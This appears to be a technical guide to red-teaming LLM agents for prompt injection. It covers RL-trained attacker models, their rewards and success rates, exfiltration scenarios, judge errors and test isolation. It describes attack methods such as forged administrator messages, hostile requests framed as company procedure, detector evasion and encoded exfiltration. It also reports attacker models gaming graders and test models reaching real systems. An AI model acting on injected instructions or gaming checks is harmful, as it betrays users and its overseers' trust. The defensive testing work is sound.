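If every attack in the group fails, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing from that group. This is normal against a strong target. If one attack in a thousand works, about 98.5% of groups of 15 attacks will contain no success. A developer who trains a model on mathematics can start with easy problems, but in attack training the difficulty comes mostly from the defence under test, as Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) point out in *PISmith*.

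In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) used plain GRPO to train an attacker that broke Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small undefended model, about 60% of the time. Against commercial or specially defended models, the success rate stayed near zero even after long training.

Rare successes can also make the attacker model stop exploring too early. Yin and colleagues found that the model soon repeats whatever happened to work, and its attacks become nearly identical before it has found one that works broadly.

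### Partial credit, comparisons and exploration

RL-Hammer, the method of Wen and colleagues, gives partial credit by attacking two models at once. Training on an easy model first and moving to the hard one afterwards had failed, because the attacker overfitted to the easy model. Partway through that training, however, it occasionally wrote an attack that worked on both. Wen and colleagues therefore trained against both from the start, with the reward

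$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the attack breaks both models,}\\ \alpha & \text{if it breaks only the hard one,}\\ 1-\alpha & \text{if it breaks only the easy one,}\\ 0 & \text{if it breaks neither,}\end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. An attack that breaks only the easy model now scores better than one that breaks neither, so the group has something to compare even when the hard model resists everything. They also dropped GRPO's usual penalty for drifting away from the original model, since an attacker has no need to stay good at anything else.

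On InjecAgent, a benchmark in which one wrong tool call counts as a success, the attacker had a success rate of 98% against GPT-4o, 72% against GPT-5 and 77% against Claude 4 Sonnet. The paper's text reports at least 80% on every target, which contradicts its results table. An attacker trained only on the easy model scored 0% against GPT-4o. The whole experiment ran on a single server with Nvidia H200 chips.

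AutoInject gets its extra signal from a second model's opinion. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, keep the best attack found so far and have GPT-4o-mini compare each new attack with it. GPT-4o-mini reasons about which of the two is more likely to work, and the probability it gives the new one becomes part of the reward:

$$R = a\,r_{\text{attack}} + b\,r_{\text{task}} + c\,r_{\text{comparison}}.$$

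Here $r_{\text{attack}}$ measures whether the attack worked. The optional term $r_{\text{task}}$ measures whether the agent still finished the user's task, because an attack is harder to notice when the task gets done. The weight $c$ changes during training so that the comparison guides the early stages without outweighing real successes later.

The comparison is only a guess about the target, but it seems useful. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, AutoInject broke GPT-5-nano in 36.57% of cases. The rate fell to 25.00% without the comparison and to 19.44% when the attacker's weights were frozen. On GPT-4.1-nano, a much easier target, the corresponding rates were 97.69%, 95.14% and 88.32%. Training therefore made a larger difference on GPT-5-nano, where successes were rarer.

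Despite the training, AutoInject works much like a search. It trains a separate 1.5-billion-parameter attacker for each pair of user task and attacker's goal, with up to 260 queries to the target per pair. On the full AgentDojo benchmark, its attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 58% of cases, compared with 23.6% for the best of the benchmark's fixed templates. Some of that gap comes from the number of attempts, since the templates involved no such search. Repeated attempts also partly explain the odd finding that GPT-5-nano completed more user tasks under attack (90.2%) than without one (80.4%). Chen and colleagues credit the reward term for completing the user's task, but keeping the best of up to 260 runs would raise the figure anyway.

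PISmith uses only the success signal from a single target and changes how training treats it. When the attacker's outputs become too uniform, the program adds a bonus for variety, which is larger while successes are rare. It also multiplies the advantage of every successful attack by

$$\gamma(\bar r) = 1 + (\gamma_{\max}-1)\,\frac{\tau-\bar r}{\tau} \quad\text{while } \bar r < \tau,$$

and by 1 after that. With Yin and colleagues' settings, $\gamma_{\max}=5$ and $\tau=0.5$, a single success among 15 attacks has its advantage raised from about 3.7 to about 17, while each failure stays at about −0.27. By the time half the attacks work, the multiplier has fallen to 1.

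Yin and colleagues tested the parts separately and together against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to ignore injections. Averaged over 13 benchmarks, the success rate per attempt was 5% with plain GRPO, 9% with the multiplier alone, 57% with the variety bonus alone and 87% with both. This order makes sense because the multiplier has no effect until an attack first succeeds.

The 87% needs a qualification because the training prompt for these benchmarks told the attacker model to present the hostile request as a recent update that the user's task now required. This probably helped the model find its first successes, but it also means the variety bonus rewarded variety only within one attack family.

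The three methods are hard to rank because their results depend heavily on the training budget. Chen and colleagues found that AutoInject's attacks often transferred to other models better than RL-Hammer's, but they gave RL-Hammer 3,900 queries, whereas the settings in Wen and colleagues' own paper (310 goals, eight attacks per goal, 40 passes through the data) come to about 99,000 attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark of injection defences, reports that RL-Hammer and PISmith both improved against nearly every defence when trained to their published schedules. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the benchmark's own attack was still the strongest against eight defences. RL-Hammer's training method is still used for testing. *Heads of Security* (2026), which proposes a new defence, uses it to train attackers against several targets, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and gives each attacker an easier second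 target.

### How GPT-Red trains

In July 2026, OpenAI described an attacker on a completely different scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, used self-play, in which an attacker and its defenders train against each other. Each round goes as follows:

1. The program picks an environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and a defender model. Most environments are ordinary agent tasks from OpenAI's other training, such as browsing, handling mail or writing code.
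2. It picks one place that the attacker may edit, usually a single tool response or a few unimportant files, and a goal, such as getting the defender to send out simulated private data. The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the original text at that place.
3. The attacker drafts attacks in a terminal and tries them out with a tool called `defender_model`. The tool puts the draft in place, runs the defender, and can return the full transcript, token probabilities and comments from judges. The attacker revises as often as its budget allows, then submits one final attack. The trial runs don't count towards the reward.
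4. Programs and judges check that the final attack is valid. They may require it to fit the format of the tool response, for example, or to stay under a certain length. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task from there. Attacker and defender receive separate rewards.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Wallace and colleagues describe the rewards in words. For a typical indirect injection they amount to something like

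$$R_{\text{attacker}} = v\,s, \qquad R_{\text{defender}} = (1-s)\,u,$$

where $v$ is 1 if the attack is valid, $s$ is 1 if it achieves its goal, and $u$ is 1 if the defender completes the user's task. A defender that protects itself by refusing to do anything gets no reward, which discourages over-blocking.

The validity check guards against cheating by the attacker model. In the email assistant's case, a stranger controls the body of one email but not the format in which the mail tool returns it. Without that limit, an attacker model could learn to forge the whole tool response, and its success rate would then measure an attack that no stranger could carry out. The check doesn't remove every shortcut, and some attackers in the related chat-based environments learned to exploit ambiguities in the automatic grader.

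Self-play also eases the shortage of successes. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, a capable model, and could test drafts before submitting one. The defenders improved gradually, so the task got harder as the attacker got better. In a smaller controlled run, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist a technique and recovered once the attacker switched to another. Early in training, the attacker made crude attempts to override the system's instructions. It began to imitate the defender's own reasoning, the technique Ye and colleagues studied, only later.

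The full training run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models, so no ordinary operator can reproduce it.

### One defender or several

In Wallace and colleagues' preliminary experiments, training against a single defender often left the attacker with a narrow set of strategies. The attacker's reward depends on whether an attack works, not on whether it is new, so once the attacker can reliably break the only defender it faces, trying other attacks would mostly reduce its reward.

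One of RL-Hammer's attackers added the same opening and closing sentences to every request, and Wen and colleagues note that these sentences could be used without the model. They tried four rewards for diversity, but these didn't solve the problem. The attacker often raised its diversity score by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text at the start, without using a new strategy. CtH was similarly repetitive, constantly claiming authority.

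When the defenders resist different attacks, no single attack works on all of them. The attacker earns more reward by first using the `defender_model` tool to probe a defender for its particular weakness. Wallace and colleagues trained one attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks it found for each against the other eight. Many did not transfer, so the attacker had not settled on one universal attack.

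It is less clear how much of this comes from the extra defenders. Jain and colleagues saw attacks transfer poorly between models even with ordinary prompted attackers, and Wallace and colleagues don't report the same measurement for an attacker trained on a single defender. Their explanation is convincing, but there are no published measurements of the benefit's size.

Letting the defender learn also seems to help. Wallace and colleagues report that attackers trained against a fixed defender did worse on other defenders and were more likely to get stuck on one strategy. In the self-play run, later versions of the attacker beat earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, so the attacker had not simply swapped old techniques for new ones.

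### What OpenAI measured

All the results for GPT-Red come from its developer, and nearly every test used OpenAI's models as both attacker and defender. The best-known result compares GPT-Red with people. Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from a public indirect prompt injection challenge held in late 2025, removed the human contestants' attacks, and had GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red write new ones. The defender was GPT-5.1, as in the challenge.

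With one attempt and no access to the defender, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human contestants on average. It did considerably better when it could test its drafts on the defender, and GPT-Red did best. Wallace and colleagues add that this doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than human attackers in general, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it wouldn't produce. The comparison couldn't have detected that skill because every scenario was fixed in advance. GPT-Red had also trained against a range of earlier OpenAI models, possibly including GPT-5.1, so the scenarios were new to it, but the defender may not have been.

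Another test used ten data-exfiltration tasks that GPT-Red had not trained on, against a Codex coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini. The attacker could work through the tasks in any order and apply what it learned on one task to the next. GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 each made three runs. They progressed at about the same rate on the easy tasks, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks on the harder ones. Ten tasks and three runs each are too few to estimate the size of GPT-Red's advantage, but the pattern matches AutoInject's results on its easy and hard targets.

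GPT-Red also attacked a working system, an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It had a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, having a new item worth over $100 ordered and offered for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. The successful message contained forged details that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator.

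OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a held-out exercise based on the same challenge, GPT-Red attacked each OpenAI model from GPT-5.3 onwards. Its success rate fell with every generation, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues note that the target had no system-level defences, so a deployed product should resist attacks better.

The 4% may understate the remaining risk. It is an average over attempts, and a persistent attacker makes many, so the ASR@k could be much higher. GPT-5.6 had also trained on attacks from the same model that tested it, so even though the test scenarios were new, an attacker that uses different methods could succeed more often.

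### When training is worth the cost

An operator can copy much of GPT-Red's design without training anything. The most valuable part is probably the tool for querying the defender. Wallace and colleagues gave a prompted attacker with frozen weights the same number of queries either as independent attempts or as a sequence in which it could learn from each result. The attacker broke more scenarios with the sequence, and this advantage grew with the number of queries. In the four-round example, the stage-by-stage feedback already lets the email assistant's attacker learn in this way.

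It also takes little effort to limit edits to a single place, check validity, and test against several versions of the assistant with different models or sanitisers. Carrying lessons from one scenario to the next takes only a file of notes.

Training a small attacker is also feasible. RL-Hammer's attacker has 8 billion parameters and PISmith's has 4 billion. Whether training is worthwhile depends first on how hard the target is to attack. Yin and colleagues compared PISmith with a prompted search that rewrites attacks using a library of strategies. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over 13 benchmarks. All the defences except Meta-SecAlign protect the same small Qwen model.

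| Defence | Prompted search | PISmith, within 10 attempts | PISmith, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 | 92 |
| PromptArmor (a model removes injections) | 92 | 100 | 92 |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 92 | 96 | 89 |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 79 | 92 | 82 |
| DataFilter (removes suspicious text) | 58 | 71 | 49 |
| DataSentinel (detector) | 45 | 63 | 52 |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B (trained model) | 21 | 100 | 87 |

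An operator relying on the prompted search would have learned nearly everything they needed to know about the weaker defences, but would have judged Meta-SecAlign fairly safe when a trained attacker could break it in practically every case. Chen and colleagues found something similar with an evolutionary search, which mutates its best attacks. It roughly matched AutoInject on two small open models, but on the banking tasks with GPT-5-nano it reached 13.9% against AutoInject's 36.57%.

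Whether training an attack model saves queries also depends on the number of scenarios. PISmith needed 15,000 queries to the target for training, then ten per scenario. On Meta-SecAlign, the prompted methods PAIR and TAP used about 44 and 48 queries per scenario, and the strategy search used about 114. At those rates, PISmith uses fewer total queries than PAIR after roughly 440 scenarios and fewer than the strategy search after about 145. For 100 scenarios, PISmith would need 16,000 queries and PAIR about 4,400. For 1,000 scenarios, PISmith would need 25,000 and PAIR about 44,000. These figures exclude the computation used for the training itself.

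These sums assume that the target stays the same. In Wen and colleagues' tests, an attacker trained on GPT-5-mini broke that model 92% of the time but never broke GPT-5. If the operator of the email assistant changed the underlying model and kept using last month's attacker, the success rate could fall to zero even if the assistant were no safer. Broader training helps somewhat. Yin and colleagues raised PISmith's success rate per attempt against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo from 24% to 52% by adding tasks from another benchmark to the training data.

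A trained attacker can also learn to evade a particular sanitiser. RL-Hammer's attacks evaded three of four injection detectors without being trained to, and all four after Wen and colleagues added evasion to the reward. The operator could likewise add the score from the email assistant's classifier to the reward, as long as most of the reward still depends on the spreadsheet leaving the company.

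For the email assistant, a prompted attacker with full feedback is better for nightly runs because it needs no retraining when an engineer changes the sanitiser. Training becomes worthwhile when that attacker has almost stopped finding anything, the operator has hundreds of scenarios to test, and the system will stay unchanged long enough for the results to be useful. A major release is a good time to do it. Several short training runs against different versions of the assistant would probably reveal more than one long run, because a single attacker readily converges on one trick.

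## Deciding whether an attack worked, and testing in isolation

An attacker model, whether prompted or trained, gets better at producing whatever the success check counts. If the check counts the wrong thing, the attacker produces more of it, and the success rate is a poor measure of whether the salary spreadsheet is safe.

### Passing, obeying and doing harm

"The attack worked" can mean three things. An attack passes the sanitiser if the hostile request is still in the text that reaches the agent's model. The model acts on the request if it tries to carry it out, for example by calling the send tool. The harmful action happens if the spreadsheet leaves the company. The test program should record all three for every attempt, because they call for different repairs. An email that passes but has no effect on the model exposes a gap in the sanitiser. A call that the recipient check blocks does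 no damage, but it shows that the model is still easily led to act on hostile requests.

A defence can also act only on the last step. The Minimizer in *Indirect Prompt Injections* removes from each tool call any data that the user's task doesn't require. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, it lowered the attack success rate from 57.7% to 18.2% without changing the text that the model read.

It is tempting to test the sanitiser and the model separately and multiply the results. Suppose 10% of attacks pass the sanitiser, and 20% of all attacks would sway the model if it had no protection. Multiplying gives 2%, but that assumes the two events are independent. The correct calculation is

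$$P(\text{pass and sway}) = P(\text{pass}) \times P(\text{sway} \mid \text{pass}).$$

If 60% of the attacks that pass the sanitiser also sway the model, the overall success rate is 0.10 × 0.60 = 6%, three times the naive estimate. This fits with 20% of all attacks swaying the model when it is tested alone, since the sanitiser blocks the attacks that make up the other 14 percentage points. The two separate rates are consistent with any overall success rate from 0% to 10%.

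The model's chance of acting on an attack probably depends on whether the attack passes the classifier. An email that reads like ordinary company procedure may pass the classifier for the same reason that the model acts on it. But a request disguised heavily enough to fool the classifier may be too garbled for the model to interpret. Most of the emails that passed the defence in the LLMail-Inject contest never led to a tool call. An adaptive attacker raises the success rate by keeping the attacks that both pass the classifier and get the model to act. If the defence includes a rewriter, even the range of 0% to 10% is unreliable, because the model reads an edited version of the attack. The operator has to run the whole system to measure the actual rate.

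### Dummy secrets, tool calls and final states

One simple way to check whether an attack worked is to plant a secret. The test program puts a unique, invented string in the salary spreadsheet and searches everything that leaves the assistant for it. Using a new string for each run lets the program trace a leak to a single email. The check works whichever tool the assistant used, but it misses a secret that leaves in an altered form. Wallace and colleagues describe an attack that hid a banned word by spelling it out in character codes, and an attacker could hide a stolen string the same way. The program should also look for encoded and partial copies. It should ignore the string in the summary shown to the user, who is allowed to see it.

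Other programs inspect the tool calls or the final state of the environment. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained a model to talk a tool-using agent into forbidden actions. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent ran the required tools with the correct arguments or leaked a sensitive string. They also used a judge to score how coherent the attacks were, but only to guide training, so its mistakes could not turn a failure into a recorded success. Without the judge, the success rate on the hardest tasks fell from 67.0% to 58.5%.

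A program that checks for success can still measure the wrong thing. Agent Security Bench, a benchmark of attacks on agents, counts any call to one of its attack tools as a success. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that several of these tools do nothing harmful, so its sanitiser did not remove requests to use them. The sanitiser's 16.3% ASR on that benchmark therefore includes harmless calls. A check on the email assistant that counted every call to the send tool would also count harmless emails, while a check for one exact address would miss a spreadsheet shared through a link. Inspecting the dummy mail server and file store after the run covers more routes, but a web request that carries the secret may leave no trace in either, so it makes sense to use several checks at once.

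Failed attacks need checking too. Nellessen and Kachman distinguish an agent that refuses a task from one that can't do it. If the dummy file search never finds the spreadsheet, every attack in that scenario fails and the assistant looks robust. The operator can test for this by having the simulated user ask the assistant to send the same file to the same address. If the assistant can't do it, the scenario can't show whether the assistant resists attacks.

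Some attacks can succeed without leaving a trace that a program can check, so a judge has to decide whether they worked. For example, an attacker may want a false statement in the summary, which the assistant can write without calling any tool.

### Ruling out impossible attacks

An attack counts as a success only if an outsider could have carried it out. GPT-Red, for example, may never change a privileged file such as the user's standing instructions to a coding agent. When it replaces a document with an image, the image has to preserve the facts the user asked for, so the defender can still finish its task. In the jailbreak environments, Wallace and colleagues also reject prompts that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for something like a translation, since the answer would give the attacker nothing new.

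The rules for the email assistant follow from what a stranger can do. A stranger can choose the subject, body and attachments of an email and send it from an address they control. They can't edit the user's request, and if the company's mail server verifies senders, they can't use a colleague's address either. A program can enforce most of these rules by giving the attacker model only the permitted fields to fill in.

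The operator should count invalid attacks separately. If the attacker model makes 1,000 attempts, 300 break the rules and 14 of the others succeed, the ASR is 1.4% of all attempts but 2% of the valid ones. An attacker model that broke the rules more often would lower the first figure without making the assistant any safer.

Validity rules restrict what the attacker can change but not what it knows. The attacker in AUTOPI, for example, knows the user's exact task. Damianakis and Psounis say that their results neither estimate the risk from real attackers nor set an upper bound on what attackers outside their study could achieve.

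### How attackers exploit the check

An attacker model can satisfy a check without causing the failure the check was meant to detect. Wallace and colleagues give an example from their chat environments, where the defender's instructions forbid emojis, symbols and pictograms, and a program checks the replies for them. The attacker asks for a reply in Chinese, and the program flags the Chinese characters and counts an innocent reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attacker models commonly exploit ambiguous edge cases like this one. Using programs instead of judges therefore doesn't remove the problem.

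The check for the email assistant's planted secret could fail in a similar way. If the program searched the summary as well as the outgoing mail, it would count an attack as successful even when the attacker model had only got the assistant to show the user their own spreadsheet.

Grading errors also occur when nobody is exploiting them. Wallace and colleagues reran the human-written attacks from the 2025 prompt injection challenge against GPT-5.6. The automatic grader recorded one success, but human inspection found that this was a mistake and no attack had worked. When a model resists almost everything, a single error can account for the entire measured attack success rate. Inspecting the recorded successes can only lower the count, so someone also has to read a sample of the recorded failures to find successes the grader missed.

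Many attack methods use a judge's scores to guide their search, so they can exploit the judge's mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judges on chatbot jailbreaks, tracked several attacks as they optimised their prompts. People rated the later outputs about as harmful as the earlier ones. One of the attacks was trained directly on a judge's verdicts, which rewards it when the judge wrongly marks an output as harmful.

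A judge is also a language model reading untrusted text. If it receives the email assistant's full transcript, it reads the hostile email too, which may sway it. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 ways of manipulating judges and eight defences, none of which offered the best combination of robustness, usefulness and cost. The operator can reduce the risk by showing the judge only the tool calls and the final summary when those are enough to decide the question. It also helps to keep the judge that guides the search separate from the check that counts successes, as Nellessen and Kachman did.

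### How often judges agree with people

To measure a judge's errors, researchers have people label a sample of its cases and compare their labels with the judge's. Yin and colleagues did this for PISmith, and *SynChain* (2026) did it for attacks on agents that operate a computer. *ASPI* (2026) covers prompt injections against agents that ask for clarification, *TAMAS* (2025) covers systems of several agents, *Is it my preference?* (2026) covers attacks on an agent's memory, and *ATTCK-R* (2026) covers jailbreaks in long conversations. In the table, kappa is agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

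| Study | Cases | Judge compared with people | People compared with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 200 | 98% agreement | 100% agreement |
| *SynChain* | 100 | 96% agreement, kappa 0.91 | not given |
| *ASPI* | 200 | kappa 0.91 | kappa 0.78 |
| *Is it my preference?* | 200 | 90% agreement, kappa 0.80 | 88.5% agreement, kappa 0.77 |
| *TAMAS* | 140 | F1 89% | not given |
| *ATTCK-R* | 300 | F1 86%, 66% and 62% for three judge models | kappa 0.73 |

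Judges do well when the question is concrete, such as whether an agent carried out a planted task. The average for *TAMAS* covers scores from 100% on direct and indirect prompt injections to 75% on agents that contradict each other. The three scores in *ATTCK-R* show that the choice of judge model matters just as much. People also disagree with each other, so the human labels used as a reference contain errors too.

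A judge can agree with people on most attacks and still have a troublesome false-alarm rate. Yin and colleagues found four disagreements in a sample of 200, all of them false alarms, and put the false-alarm rate at 2% at most. But a judge can only raise a false alarm about an attack that failed, so the rate should be calculated from the failed attacks alone. If half of the attacks failed, it was 4%. *SynChain* also had four false alarms and no misses. Its kappa implies that people confirmed either 32 or 64 of the 100 attacks, which makes the false-alarm rate about 6% or 11%.

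Judging whether a text is harmful is harder. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares eight automatic evaluators on the same chatbot replies. One chatbot, when asked to write fake news, produced an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla. An evaluator that only looks for refusals counts this as a successful attack, whereas a person may decide that it couldn't plausibly harm anyone. An operator has to decide in advance whether an attack succeeds whenever the chatbot follows the instruction, or only when the reply could plausibly cause harm.

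One of the researchers labelled 1,040 of the replies by hand and found 48 real successes, or 4.6%. The evaluators' estimates of the attack success rate (ASR), measured separately on each of the two target models, ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Two evaluators ranked the models' vulnerability in opposite orders, while the human labels showed little difference between the models. For one judge that scored replies from 1 to 5, the ASR fell from 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes to 1.3% when only 5s did. The judge closest to the human labels (kappa 0.81) gave a yes-or-no answer under stated criteria. Another annotator might have labelled some replies differently, but that wouldn't remove the disagreements between the evaluators.

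*A Coin Flip for Safety*, by contrast, compares four judges with several thousand human labels and finds them little better than chance on average. This is partly because people labelled only the outputs that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the many obvious refusals that any judge gets right. The audit therefore doesn't contradict the 96% or 98% agreement on agent transcripts, but it does show that a second judge may be of little help in separating the first judge's correct flags from its false alarms. On some topics, the judges were nearly unanimous and still wrong, so a majority vote wouldn't fix the problem either.

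Changing the judge can also change the results of the same test. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used two judges to assess the same unsafe tool use by agents. In the email environment, the paper's method scored 56.4% with one judge and 45.8% with the other. The method beat the baseline with both judges, but its lead fell from about 25 percentage points to 12.

### When real successes are rare

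Even a good judge does badly when almost every attack fails. Suppose the attacker model makes 10,000 attempts on the email assistant in a night and 50 of them really succeed. The judge catches 95% of real successes and raises a false alarm on 2% of failures. It then flags

$$0.95 \times 50 + 0.02 \times 9{,}950 = 47.5 + 199 \approx 247$$

attempts. Only 47.5 of these are real, or about 19%. The reported ASR is 2.5%, five times the true 0.5%.

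These error rates are realistic. In the study by Wan and colleagues, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 caught 45 of the 48 real successes (94%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 992 failures (2.0%). About 4.6% of the attacks in that study worked, and 69% of the classifier's flags were correct. If only 0.5% of attacks had worked, the same error rates would have made about one flag in five correct.

With a weaker judge, nearly all the flags would be false alarms. *ATTCK-R* estimates that its judge has a false-alarm rate of about 12% and a miss rate of about 15%. In the email example, that judge would flag about 1,240 attempts, of which about 3% would be successful attacks. *ATTCK-R* estimates that these mistakes make its ASR wrong by about 2.5 percentage points. With those rates, the error can be that small only if the true ASR is between about 35% and 54%, where false alarms and misses nearly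 cancel out. At a true ASR of 0.5%, the judge would overstate the ASR by almost 12 points.

Even if the judge caught all 50 successful attacks, only 20% of its flags would be correct, up from 19%. For half to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to just under 0.5%.

The operator can correct the total with a standard formula. If $q$ is the share of attempts that the judge flags, $c$ its catch rate and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the estimated true ASR is

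$$\frac{q-f}{c-f}.$$

With the figures above, this gives (2.465% − 2%) / (95% − 2%) = 0.5%, which is the true rate. But the estimate depends heavily on $f$, and would be 1.0% if the operator believed that $f$ was 1.5%. A sample of 200 labelled cases can't distinguish 1.5% from 2%, so the correction is of little use when successes are this rare. It also can't identify which of the flagged emails are real attacks. A program that checks whether the spreadsheet left is far better where one exists, and people can review the few hundred cases that no program can check.

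False alarms distort ASR@k even more. If no attack works in a scenario and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-f)^k$. With $f$ at 2%, that is 18% after ten attempts and 64% after 50. After a false alarm, a search that stops at its first success would end before finding a real attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a case of this with an attack that samples many variants of a prompt. It had the highest success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after correcting for the judge's false alarms. The audit recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each scenario before concluding that the attack worked.

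### Harmless twins

The operator also needs to know how often the defences block legitimate email. This can be tested with harmless twins, which are legitimate emails that share the features that make an attack suspicious. For example, the attack that presents sending the spreadsheet as company procedure could have a twin in which the finance department reminds staff of a real procedure for sending files to the auditors. A sanitiser that blocks both is reacting to the topic rather than the attack. If it blocks 95% of the attacks and 60% of their twins, it handles at most 40% of the pairs correctly, even though its ASR is low.

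For each twin, the test should check whether the assistant completed the user's task, which here means reporting the procedure in the finance email correctly. Counting how many twins pass isn't enough, because the rewriter could let the email through but delete the sentence that explains the procedure, which would make the summary useless.

For the same reason, researchers report task completion beside ASR. *Indirect Prompt Injections* measures completion both without attacks and under attack. These are some of its results for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, in per cent:

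| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 50.0 | 57.7 |
| Injection detector | 41.5 | 21.1 | 8.0 |
| Filter on available tools | 73.1 | 56.3 | 6.8 |
| Sanitizer (rewriting model) | 74.1 | 69.2 | 0.0 |

The detector and the tool filter have almost the same ASR, but the detector prevents the agent from doing half of its normal work. Without a defence, attacks cut task completion from 83% to 50%, so an injection can ruin the user's task as well as carry out the attacker's. The Sanitizer's 0% ASR was measured against AgentDojo's fixed standard attack, and *Indirect Prompt Injections* itself criticises the benchmarks for weak attacks. An adaptive attacker could well succeed more often.

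### Keeping the test away from real systems

The attacks in these tests are meant to work, and the agent under attack can open files and send mail, so the test environment has to prevent real harm while still showing what would have happened.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what can happen when isolation fails. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, affecting three organisations, in which a model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them, and neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that supplied the environment knew. For most of each run, the models mistook the real systems for part of the exercise.

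The earliest incidents dated from April 2026. Anthropic found them only in late July, when it searched its records after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was the second major AI lab to make such a disclosure that month. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It has an interest in that interpretation, and at the time it was still discussing an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI models. Either way, the isolation failed for months without anyone noticing. These were hacking exercises, so the rate of six in 141,006 runs doesn't carry over to an email assistant. But a schedule of 10,000 attempts a night reaches the same number of runs in about two weeks,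 which gives even a very rare failure many chances to occur.

For the email assistant, the operator can keep the production sanitiser and recipient check and replace only the systems behind them. A simulated send tool logs each message instead of delivering it. The mailbox, contacts and files belong to an invented employee, and the passwords in them don't work. The test machine holds no live credentials, so an attacker who takes complete control of the assistant still has nothing real to use. The network blocks all outbound traffic. If the models are hosted elsewhere, the only exception is a gateway to the model provider, which has its own key.

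The attacker model needs the same confinement, particularly if it can write and run code, as GPT-Red does. The judge needs no tools.

The operator should also test the isolation itself. Anthropic concludes that carefully checking every internet path beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal its problem sooner. It also recommends telling models which systems are in scope and holding outside vendors to the same standards. Before each nightly run, a small program can try to reach an outside server from the test machine and cancel the run if it succeeds. Stating the scope in the prompt is worthwhile, but it can't replace the network block, because a model that believes a false description of its surroundings will act on it.

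Simulation makes the test less realistic. A dummy mail server that accepts messages the real one would reject produces false successes, and one without shared links misses attacks that leak files through them. An operator could therefore retry its strongest attacks on a closed copy of the production system, still with dummy accounts, much as GPT-Red moved from a simulated vending machine to the real one.

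Spending needs limits because a full AUTOPI sweep of 100 scenarios can take 52,900 runs of the agent, and an attack can send the agent into a long loop of tool calls. The test program can cap the attempts, time and tokens for each scenario, while the gateway enforces a nightly budget. The test program should record a run that hits a cap as unfinished, not as a failed attack, because the attack may have caused the loop.

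## Turning successful attacks into a regression suite

In the four-round example, the fourth email got the salary spreadsheet out of the company by presenting the transfer as company procedure. An engineer who found that email could block it within minutes, but a reworded copy might still get through, and a change of model three months later might let the original through again. To catch both, the operator can keep a regression suite, a collection of stored attacks and harmless cases that a program reruns after changes.

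### From a successful email to a stored test

The engineer first replays the email 20 times in a clean copy of the test environment, and it succeeds 13 times. (All the figures for this email are invented.) The 13 successes don't include the run in which the attacker model found the email, because the search selected the email for succeeding in that run. Each replay has to start from the raw email, because a copy saved after the normaliser would leave the normaliser untested. If none of the replays had succeeded, the engineer would have kept the transcript but added no test, because the first success might have been a fluke or a fault in the test environment.

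Next, the engineer removes one part of the email at a time and replays the rest. The attack succeeds in 12 of 20 runs without the greeting, in 4 without the reference to the salary review, and in none without the claim that company procedure requires the transfer. It therefore depends on the claimed procedure and, to a lesser degree, on fitting the topic. The shortened email is easier to study, but the suite should also keep the original, because the greeting might matter once someone changes the classifier.

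The engineer then assigns the email to an attack family, a group of attacks that use the same technique in different words. A program can do part of this by comparing texts. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, did so for Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write instructions for a language model that guards their account and try to talk their way past other players' guards. They broke each attack into overlapping five-character sequences and measured how many sequences two attacks share:

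$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of sequences. An attack joined an existing group if its estimated similarity to the group's first member was at least 0.6. This sorted 271,378 distinct texts into 121,226 groups.

A coder who didn't know the study's questions then read 130 pairs of attacks, each pair drawn from the same group, and found that 98% of the pairs shared a technique. The coder also read 30 pairs that the threshold of 0.6 had separated but a threshold of 0.5 would have joined, and 73% of those shared a technique. Comparing texts therefore rarely groups different techniques together, but it often splits one technique across several groups. It works well for finding near-copies, but a person or a judge has to name the family. The engineer has taken this email apart and so knows that its family is "an obligation presented as background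 information".

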